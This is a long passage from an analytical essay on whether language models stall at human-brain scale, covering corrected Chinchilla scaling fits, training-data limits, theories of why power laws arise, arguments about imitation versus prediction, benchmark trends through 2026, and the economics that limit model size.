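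With the corrected constants, going from one trillion to 100 trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.026, almost the same as before. But the data penalty at 15 trillion tokens is 0.032, well under half the original figure. The table compares the two sets of constants for several amounts of text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
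| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.808 | 1.881 |
| 100 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.781 | 1.855 |
| 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1.733 | 1.834 |
| 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.718 | 1.829 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

### How much text a brain-scale model would need

At the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 100 trillion parameters needs two quadrillion tokens, the 2,000 trillion in the table. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

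6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations.

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The brain-scale run would take 2,400 times as many.

Training text may run out before computing power does. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, about a seventh the size of a brain-scale model.

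Developers can use the same text more than once, but with diminishing benefit. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, give a formula from earlier work for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

effective text = U + U × d × (1 − e^(−R/d))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of times the developer repeats it, and d is a constant fitted to experiments. If d is large, the first few repetitions are worth nearly as much as new text, but all the repetitions together are worth at most d times the original text. Epoch's estimate already allows for some repetition, so repeating the text would not close the whole gap.

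The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is also less certain at this size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the amount of computation, C, in proportion to

C^((α − β)/(α + β))

The best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant only if the two exponents are equal. They are nearly equal in the corrected fit, which gives a ratio of about 13 for a network with 100 trillion parameters. With the published constants, the difference between the exponents (0.34 and 0.28) raises the ratio to about 520, so the same network would need 52 quadrillion tokens. The two fits use the same set of experiments but differ by a factor of 40 in how much text a brain-scale model would need.

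*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The lack of brain-scale products is therefore poor evidence that models stop improving at that size.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest network in Hoffmann's experiments had 16 billion parameters. A network with 100 trillion would be about 6,000 times larger, and the two quadrillion tokens would be 4,000 times the most text used in any run. Chinchilla was only about four times larger than the largest network in the fit.

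Hoffmann's team also overstated the precision of their results. They reported that the best network size grows with computation raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and found that the range should be more than forty times as wide. This correction does not affect the main finding that network size and the amount of training text should grow together.

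The corrected value of E, the best possible loss, has a standard error of 0.03, slightly more than the whole predicted gain from enlarging a model from one trillion to 100 trillion parameters. The formula therefore can't show how close a model of either size is to the best possible loss.

Estimates of how much extra parameters help are more consistent. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from another collection of web text. Its constants give a gain of about 0.025 for the same hundredfold increase, close to the other two estimates. But all three fits are based on experiments that Hoffmann's team ran on small networks, so their agreement doesn't show that the trend continues to brain scale.

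A better test is to fit the formula to small training runs and see how well it predicts larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) did this with Hoffmann's data. The formula described the data well when fitted to every run, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicted the larger ones less accurately the more computation they had used.

Caballero and colleagues propose a more flexible formula that lets the loss follow one power law up to a certain size and then bend smoothly into another. They report considerably more accurate predictions on a variety of tasks, including an example where several quantities were ten times larger than in the fitted data. A prediction for brain-sized models would have to extrapolate much further than that. A ceiling is also easier to imagine if the curve can bend, since it could do so at a size nobody has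 tried.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also criticise the standard formula in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, arguing that it often fits worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. They prefer to fit a separate curve for network size at each amount of text. They also compared power laws with exponential curves. An exponential curve becomes practically flat beyond a certain size, so this comparison helps test the plateau argument. For network size, the power law's average squared error was 5 to 100 times smaller in all but one case. This is good evidence against an early ceiling in the networks they tested, but these were small, and many had only two layers.

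### Why power laws arise, and when they should end

Knowing why loss follows a power law would help researchers predict where that pattern stops. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) describes two earlier explanations. In one, a network approximates a smooth function by dividing it into small pieces, much as a mapmaker approximates a coastline with short straight lines. A larger network can use more and smaller pieces, so its approximation is closer. When the data can vary in more independent ways, the network needs more pieces for the same improvement, so loss falls more slowly as the network grows.

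The other explanation is that predicting text requires many separate skills, and networks learn the most often needed ones first. A larger network can learn more of the rare skills, but each lowers the average loss less than the one before. If how often skills are needed follows a power law, so does the loss.

Brill tries to unite the two explanations with percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed points join into clusters. Each cluster is a set of examples that the same skill can handle. When links between examples are scarce, there are many clusters of very different sizes, which correspond to separate skills. When links are common, one huge cluster dominates, and learning means approximating a single function. Brill has so far tested the theory only on small artificial datasets. He assumes that real tasks can be arbitrarily complex, in which case a growing network would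 never run out of things to learn.

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) consider data generated from a fixed number of hidden features, so there is a limit to what a network can learn from it. Some features matter much more than others. In their model, each new training example lets the network learn about one more feature, and the network needs one more parameter to represent it. The loss therefore flattens if the developer adds only parameters or only examples.

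The power law holds only while both numbers are well below the number of hidden features. Once either exceeds that number, the network's performance levels off because of the data.

This is the best theoretical argument for a ceiling that brains and machines might share. Both learn about the same world, so if it had only about 100 trillion learnable features, extra synapses and extra parameters might stop being useful at similar sizes. But nobody has measured the number of hidden features in text or images, and nothing in the model links that number to the size of a brain. The limit would also depend on the task, so a network trained on richer data could keep improving at larger sizes. Maloney and colleagues warn that their mathematics covers a simplified network that, unlike real ones, can't learn its own features.

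Barkeshli and colleagues found that power laws in loss can arise without the kind of data Maloney's model assumes. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 lines and generated sequences by moving randomly between connected points. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. They trained small language models to predict the next point, and the loss still fell as a power law as model size and the amount of data grew. The power laws for language models may therefore not end where a power law in the text does.

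### What a small drop in loss is worth

A gain of 0.027 nats per token can matter, because the most important errors can contribute even less to the loss. At about four characters per token, the gain is roughly 0.01 bits per character, half of the upper limit that *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives for the benefit of learning which pronoun goes with a name. According to the essay, mistakes such as describing a character in a story as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

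The theory of separate skills explains why. If a network learns a skill that it needs for one token in a million, and the skill lowers the loss on that token by three nats, the average loss falls by only 0.000003 nats. A total gain of 0.027 nats could come from 9,000 such skills or entirely from remembering more names and dates, and it is impossible to tell which from the loss alone.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable, and compares them to decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone handles ordinary actions well, such as picking up a mug, and people differ mostly in rare choices. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a very small improvement in the average can make a big difference. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't show that a network will learn the rare skills that matter. The essay itself lists reasons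 for doubt, including that a network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or might need more text than exists to learn it.

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is some evidence that modest reductions in loss can matter. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt. According to the essay, GPT-3 roughly halved the loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was only about a quarter. The correction strengthens the essay's point, since the new abilities came with a smaller reduction in loss. But the essay's author knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear, or who could do so for the next model.

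*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a later essay by the same author, notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict text better than people do on average, yet people are far better at most real tasks. This may be because people are better at predicting the words that matter most, while the average loss counts every token equally. If so, a network at brain scale could keep lowering its loss without becoming much more capable, or become more capable while its loss barely changed.

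### A brain-sized network trained on a child's share of text

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern also points out that nobody knows how large a language model can get before extra size stops helping it learn more from each example. He proposes an experiment at about human-brain size, training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. That is roughly the amount of text researchers use to imitate a child's exposure to language.

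The idea comes partly from a phenomenon called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes replaces the memorised answers with a general method and begins to solve new problems too. Gwern suspects that current language models rarely make this change because they settle on the nearest solution that works, which depends heavily on memorisation.

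The proposal is to repeatedly raise the learning rate, so that large training steps move the network away from such solutions, and then lower it. The training text would be as varied as possible and contain little worth memorising. The essay predicts that the network would do badly for much of its training and remember few facts, but would eventually handle unfamiliar problems more reliably than current models.

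Having far more parameters than examples is less of a problem than statisticians once thought. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate this by fitting curves to noisy measurements. As they add parameters, the error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when there are as many parameters as measurements, and then falls again. The second fall depends on a fitting method that favors simple curves, so that the extra parameters make only small adjustments for the noise. Gwern is betting that large training steps would similarly push a language model toward simple solutions.

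The Chinchilla formula does not support this bet. With the corrected constants, it predicts a loss of about 4.1 for a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 100 million words, and only a slightly higher loss for a network a hundredth of the size. However, the proposed network would have roughly one token per million parameters, far outside the formula's range. The nearest evidence comes from five runs in Hoffmann's data with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of them had losses up to 70 percent higher than networks trained with similar computation, so Gwern's idea would have to overcome a serious weakness of ordinary training.

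The experiment would need little computation. One pass through the text would take about 8 × 10²² operations, 1/500 of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, although the network would probably need many passes. Memory would be a bigger obstacle, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each.

Gwern suggests first testing the new kind of training on small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 percent of problems and check whether the training makes the loss on those problems fall faster as networks grow. Gwern rates the essay's idea as "unlikely" and says there is essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters.

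If a brain-sized network trained in this way did better on new problems than a smaller one trained on the same text, the human brain might not be too large for a lifetime of experience. If it did no better, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the training method rather than the network's size.

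## Whether models stall at human level

Nobody has run Gwern's experiment, so there is no direct test of a language model at human-brain size. The many comparisons between models and people are a poor test of the plateau argument, because a ceiling at human brain size is different from a ceiling at human ability. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person and far simpler than a brain. Models could likewise surpass people while much smaller than a brain, or reach the brain's size and still fall short of human ability.

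The idea of a ceiling at human ability also has its own argument, which has nothing to do with evolution.

### The argument from imitation

If a language model learned to predict people's writing perfectly, nobody could tell its text from theirs, so it seems that the model could at best equal the people it learned from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training, applies this reasoning to a model that learns when to search for information by copying recorded examples. A model that copied them perfectly would be as good at that decision as the person or model that produced them, and more examples from the same source wouldn't make it better.

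David Silver, a key developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton make a broader version of the claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They expect superhuman ability to come from systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

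This argument has an advantage over the plateau argument because it is based on how developers train models, not on an analogy with brains. But it applies only to models that learn by imitation, and even for those it needs more support.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky replied that a predictor may need to be cleverer than the writer it predicts. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403. A model that reads the page from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to work out the factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, a model reading a scientific paper has to predict results that the researchers only had to write down.

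Yudkowsky made the same point about mistakes. To predict which error a particular person will make, a model has to know that person well but needn't be prone to the error itself, just as an actress can play a fool convincingly without being one. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the same reply to the view that the smartest authors set a limit on what models can do.

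Yudkowsky also claimed that predicting text is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected that being a human has no top score either, since nobody predicts perfectly what their own eyes will see next. They argued that the comparison depends on how well each task must be done, and that predicting text just well enough to pass for a typical person may be no harder than being one. They still accepted the narrower claim that training continues to reward better prediction after a model reaches human level.

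The narrower claim answers the argument from imitation, but it doesn't show that any network will get past human level. For example, a network could be trained forever with a reward for factoring large numbers and never learn how to do it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token training with how brains may learn. Under the theory of predictive coding, a brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its synapses to predict better. If the theory is right, people also learned to reason by being trained to predict. This is a good answer to the objection that prediction is too simple a task to produce intelligence, but a weaker answer to the argument from imitation, because sensory input comes directly from the world and most text contains what people already think about it.

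Developers also need a way to elicit a model's better answers. A model that accurately continues a beginner's essay will write like a beginner, even if it has learned to write better.

### Beating the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found one such way in *Transcendence*, using chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in a game's record. The training data included moves and results but not the board or the rules. One network trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

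The result depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the network assigns to a player making it, so it also makes blunders. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. At the lowest temperature, the networks trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500.

Lowering the temperature works like a vote. If weak players mostly know the right move but blunder in different ways, the most common move is better than a typical player's move. The network limited to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 30 percent of the time at the lowest temperature and 23 percent at a temperature of 1. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have had serious consequences. Zhang and colleagues also proved that without lowering the temperature, a perfect imitator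 could never beat its best teacher, because its average result would be the average of theirs. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position.

The third network did not beat its limit of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think the players it learned from were too much alike, and they found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. The experiment disproves the claim that an imitator can never beat its teachers, but this method stopped working at a level far below a chess master's. Zhang and colleagues say the experiment is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

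A later experiment shows how much voting can improve accuracy when mistakes are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up a set of facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them and were wrong about the rest. They trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 gave scattered wrong ones.

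Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues studied two other ways a model could do better than any single source. One relies on experts writing mostly about what they know. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so a model that follows the usual text on each subject will tend to follow the right expert. The other is to combine facts that no one person has all of. For example, a question about whether a code is legal needs both the lawyer's knowledge and the cryptographer's. Of the three methods, only combining facts could give an answer that none of the experts could.

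### Rewarding correct answers

Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the correct ones. A model that at first solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts may, after enough rounds, solve it most of the time, even if nobody ever wrote down how. The method needs at least an occasional success, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

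*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives two older examples. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became better than any person. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising on millions of problems, with the program Lean checking every proof.

Reinforcement learning reached widely used language models soon afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that beat the average competitor in AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, and 96.3 percent of human participants on the programming site Codeforces. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts with access to the web did better than the model. These scores are from January 2025 and long out of date, but they show that "human level" is not a single threshold, since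 a model can outperform the average contestant and still fall short of specialists.

All of these successes needed a reliable way to check answers. In law, medicine or long-term strategy, checking may take years or be impossible, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* points out that people can't reliably grade work that is better than their own. If models stall at human level anywhere, it is most likely to be in fields like these, where the only reward is a person's opinion.

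### Scores up to autumn 2026

The broadest measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. The table lists some of the models that held the record.

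| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

There is no slowdown in these figures. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to the release of GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from then until June 2026. In September 2026, Epoch put OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, at 167. The closest thing to a stall came in the year after GPT-4, when the best score rose by only 0.3 points. Larger gains resumed within months, so it would have been a mistake to announce a plateau in early 2024.

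The index doesn't mark human level, and a one-point increase near the top of the scale doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in ability as one near the bottom. So it can show that progress continued while models were surpassing people on various tests, but not how far they surpassed them.

Mathematics has seen some of the fastest gains. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 38 percent on Tier 4. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the launch figures. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June Epoch published a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some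 of the improvement may come from removing problems that had no correct answer on file.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If its models had simply learned those solutions, they should do better on these problems than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. The result suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro, an older model, did not rely on learned answers, but it doesn't show whether newer models do.

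FrontierMath's problems come from many branches of mathematics, and few people could work in all of them. A model that equalled a good specialist in each branch would therefore score higher overall than any individual, even if the best mathematician in each branch were still better than the model.

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether models are limited to what people have written. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent). Unless an overlooked paper already contained the answers, it found two results that weren't in its training text. The 66 failures aren't evidence that models stall at human level, since mathematicians hadn't solved those problems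 either.

Models have had more trouble with ARC-AGI-3, which puts them in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve every environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the best model at 0.5 percent in March 2026 and another model at 30 percent in July. The foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives Astra 62.7 percent with its standard software.

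OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9 percent instead. That figure is also genuine, but it comes from a setup with extra features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context as it works. OpenAI also quotes a statement that Astra used actions more efficiently than a human baseline on 96 percent of levels, which fits this second setup much better than the first. On the like-for-like measure, Astra was clearly short of a perfect score in September, although the rate of improvement does not look like a stall.

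Persuasion, by contrast, has no answer key. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. But donations can be counted, so success is still easy to measure, and the result is weaker evidence about skills such as legal judgement.

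### Gains without added parameters

These results are strong evidence against a general ceiling at human ability. They are much weaker evidence about model size, because the companies with the leading models don't publish parameter counts, and changes other than size clearly improved the scores.

Models whose size is public show how large those other effects can be. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 129 on Epoch's index in July 2024. By April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 scored 145 with 35 billion, less than a tenth as many. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of another model, both with 235 billion parameters. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8 and the other 139. The software around a model also matters, since Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same network but differ by 37 points.

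All of these scores are therefore consistent with a plateau at 100 trillion parameters. For the same reason, the rise in Epoch's index doesn't prove that extra parameters still help.

The scores do conflict with the version of the plateau argument that measures brain size by training computation. By 2024, the computation used to train networks had passed Carlsmith's central estimate for a human adult, and progress on the index sped up that year.

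### The sceptics

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) doubted that falling loss would make larger models smarter fast enough to matter. He accepted that their loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the limit set by the text, and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities. But if the important abilities depended on the last small reduction in loss, reaching them might take an impossible amount of computation.

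His main evidence was a comparison with BERT-Large, an older language model 500 times smaller than GPT-3. With further training on particular language tasks, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 did with a few examples in its prompt. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than the tests revealed, or the 500-fold increase in size had added surprisingly little. He also suspected that larger models did better on such tests partly because they were better at guessing what the tester wanted.

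He expected larger models to be very useful but "banal", with no new kind of intelligence compared with GPT-2. He thought they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. When he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed it.

The forecast about reasoning has held up poorly, given what models now do in mathematics. But it was about making text predictors larger, and developers have also changed how they train models. Epoch finds that models without the newer reasoning methods still improved by 6 points a year, less than half the rate of models with them. That fits his suspicion that size alone would bring slower progress, but nobody knows how much of either rate came from size.

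In a later post, *gpt-4 prediction*, he was more doubtful that anyone could forecast particular abilities. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator, and neither it nor ChatGPT could read Morse code. He was tempted to predict that GPT-4 couldn't either, but realised he had no real basis for saying at what size a model would learn it. Predictions that models will never gain a particular ability have the same problem.

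Some prominent researchers remain sceptical. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, disputed in September 2026 that Astra is artificial general intelligence, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. Both could be right even if models beat people on most tests, because a test covers only a small part of what people do. Noze reports that Astra's score on a test of breaking into software falls from 100 percent to 39 percent when the test is rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which suggests that much of the higher score came from familiarity with old cases.

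Learning from practice may be a more basic weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test of whether models improve with experience at a complex board game. As of July 2026, they struggled to improve, while people usually get better at a game by playing it. Astra came out two months later, so the result may already be out of date. Even if the weakness persists, it doesn't support a limit at brain size. LeCun objects to the design of language models, and a network that can't learn from its own games might have the same trouble at a hundredth of the brain's size or a hundred times it.

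## What limits model size in place of metabolism

Models could stop growing even if larger ones kept getting better. A developer that wants to make a profit should enlarge a model only until the next increase costs as much as the extra ability is worth to its customers. Natural selection may have settled the size of the human brain by a similar balance, with food as the cost and offspring as the benefit. For a model that people pay to use, growth should stop where

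extra value per answer × number of answers = extra training cost + (extra cost per answer × number of answers)

A developer pays for training once, so the training cost per answer falls as more people use the model. But the developer also pays to run the model for every answer. Wide use therefore makes expensive training easier to justify, but it doesn't remove the cost of running a large network.

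### What a larger model costs

Training a network with 100 trillion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. With that much computing power, the site would need about 68 years to finish the run. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1.7 trillion.

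The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.829 for the finished network and 1.881 for a network with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training the smaller network would cost about $125 million at the same price. The formula predicts no ceiling between the two, but it seems unlikely that anyone would pay 13,000 times as much for that improvement. A mixture-of-experts version of the finished network that used 5 percent of its parameters for each token might cost a twentieth as much, around $85 billion, though its loss might be higher.

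Large models also cost more to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for the smaller GPT-4o. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to the difference in size.

Users' dislike of waiting also limits model size. Chips have to read the active parameters from memory for each new token, so a larger network tends to answer more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* calculated that OpenAI could comfortably produce more than 100 tokens a second for each user only with a model much smaller than GPT-4. GPT-4o was perhaps an eighth the size of GPT-4. Parameters that a model stores but doesn't use for a given token affect speed less. Nesov argues in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that total size can therefore grow until the model barely fits on the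 hardware that serves it.

A developer can often get the same loss from a smaller network by training it on more text. By the corrected formula, a network with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as a network half its size trained on about 55 trillion. Training the smaller network would take 38 percent more computation, but each answer would take half as much. The smaller network would use less computation overall once users had sent and received about 45 trillion tokens, which would take ten million people using 15,000 tokens a day each about ten months.

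The supply of public text limits this saving, because a network a quarter of the original size would need about 560 trillion tokens, nearly twice the estimated usable stock.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 followed in August. Each full generation of GPT had historically used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it ran more experiments.

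The explanation is how developers split computation between two stages of training. In pre-training, a network learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers improve its answers, for example by rewarding correct solutions. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more post-training productively, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

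In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Newer methods would give about the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. The real saving depends on the task, but if it is anywhere near that large, enlarging the network would have been a poor use of money even if every added parameter still improved performance.

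OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to a network as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step in the old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed those chips to answer users and run experiments.

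Running costs may have encouraged OpenAI to choose a smaller model, but Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller network to reproduce the large one's answers.

GPT-4.5 was disappointing, but the evidence suggests that increasing model size still helped. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how test scores rise with pre-training, using eight of Meta's Llama 3 models with one billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4, and its scores matched or beat the trend. Comparing models from two companies this way is crude, but the result suggests that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its size predicted, while other methods improved models more cheaply.

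Epoch AI predicted that the cheap gains from post-training would not last. Developers were increasing post-training so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the budget, and further increases would then cost as much as more pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it uses for training, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast against GPT-6 Astra.

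### Model size as a business decision

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that the size of future models was ultimately a business decision. They thought cost was holding customers back more than any lack of ability in the models. When an AI agent calls a model dozens of times to finish one task, the customer pays for each call. They pointed out that GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least about as capable, and that Anthropic's and Google's newer models had also become cheaper and better.

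They compared models to aeroplanes, which stopped getting faster in the 1970s largely because airlines cared more about fuel use than speed. Earlier speed records gave no sign that this was about to happen. They wrote that model size might still grow a hundredfold, or might already have stopped growing.

GPT-5 fits their argument well, but developers seem to have since returned to larger models. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles estimates of model sizes, describes a method that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. Li tested how many facts a model could recall and compared its score with those of 89 open-weight models of known size. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The central figure is about a fifteenth of the number of synapses in a human brain. Few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.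 A model could also know more facts because it had better training text rather than because it is larger.

A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates similar sizes from what each company's hardware can hold. Its guess for GPT-5 is 300 to 900 billion parameters, because OpenAI served it on machines with eight chips. Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion if it runs on Google's newer chips, which work in groups of 9,216. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a group has about 1,770 terabytes. A network with 100 trillion parameters would fill 200 terabytes, so it would fit, though it might be too slow or expensive to sell.

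If these guesses are right, developers built smaller models when large ones were expensive to serve, and larger ones when better hardware arrived. We would expect this pattern if a trade-off determines model size. If GPT-4o had been small because extra parameters were useless, better hardware would have given developers no reason to build larger models again.

Spending has also risen sharply. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, and Alphabet raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion, according to Transformer. For 2026, Tom's Hardware reported combined planned spending of about $725 billion by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 77 percent more than the year before. This is strong evidence that companies value more computation, but weaker evidence that they want larger networks, because the same chips can serve more customers, run more experiments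 or let a small model reason for longer.

### One brain and one data centre

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In September 2026, Colossus 2 had the most power of any data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 946 megawatts, enough to run about 47 million brains. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still describes Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity.

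A data centre runs many jobs at once for many users, while a brain works for one person, so it doesn't follow that a machine needs 47 million times as much power as a person to think. The 946 megawatts is the most that the computing hardware can draw, not what it uses at a given moment, and it excludes power for cooling. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

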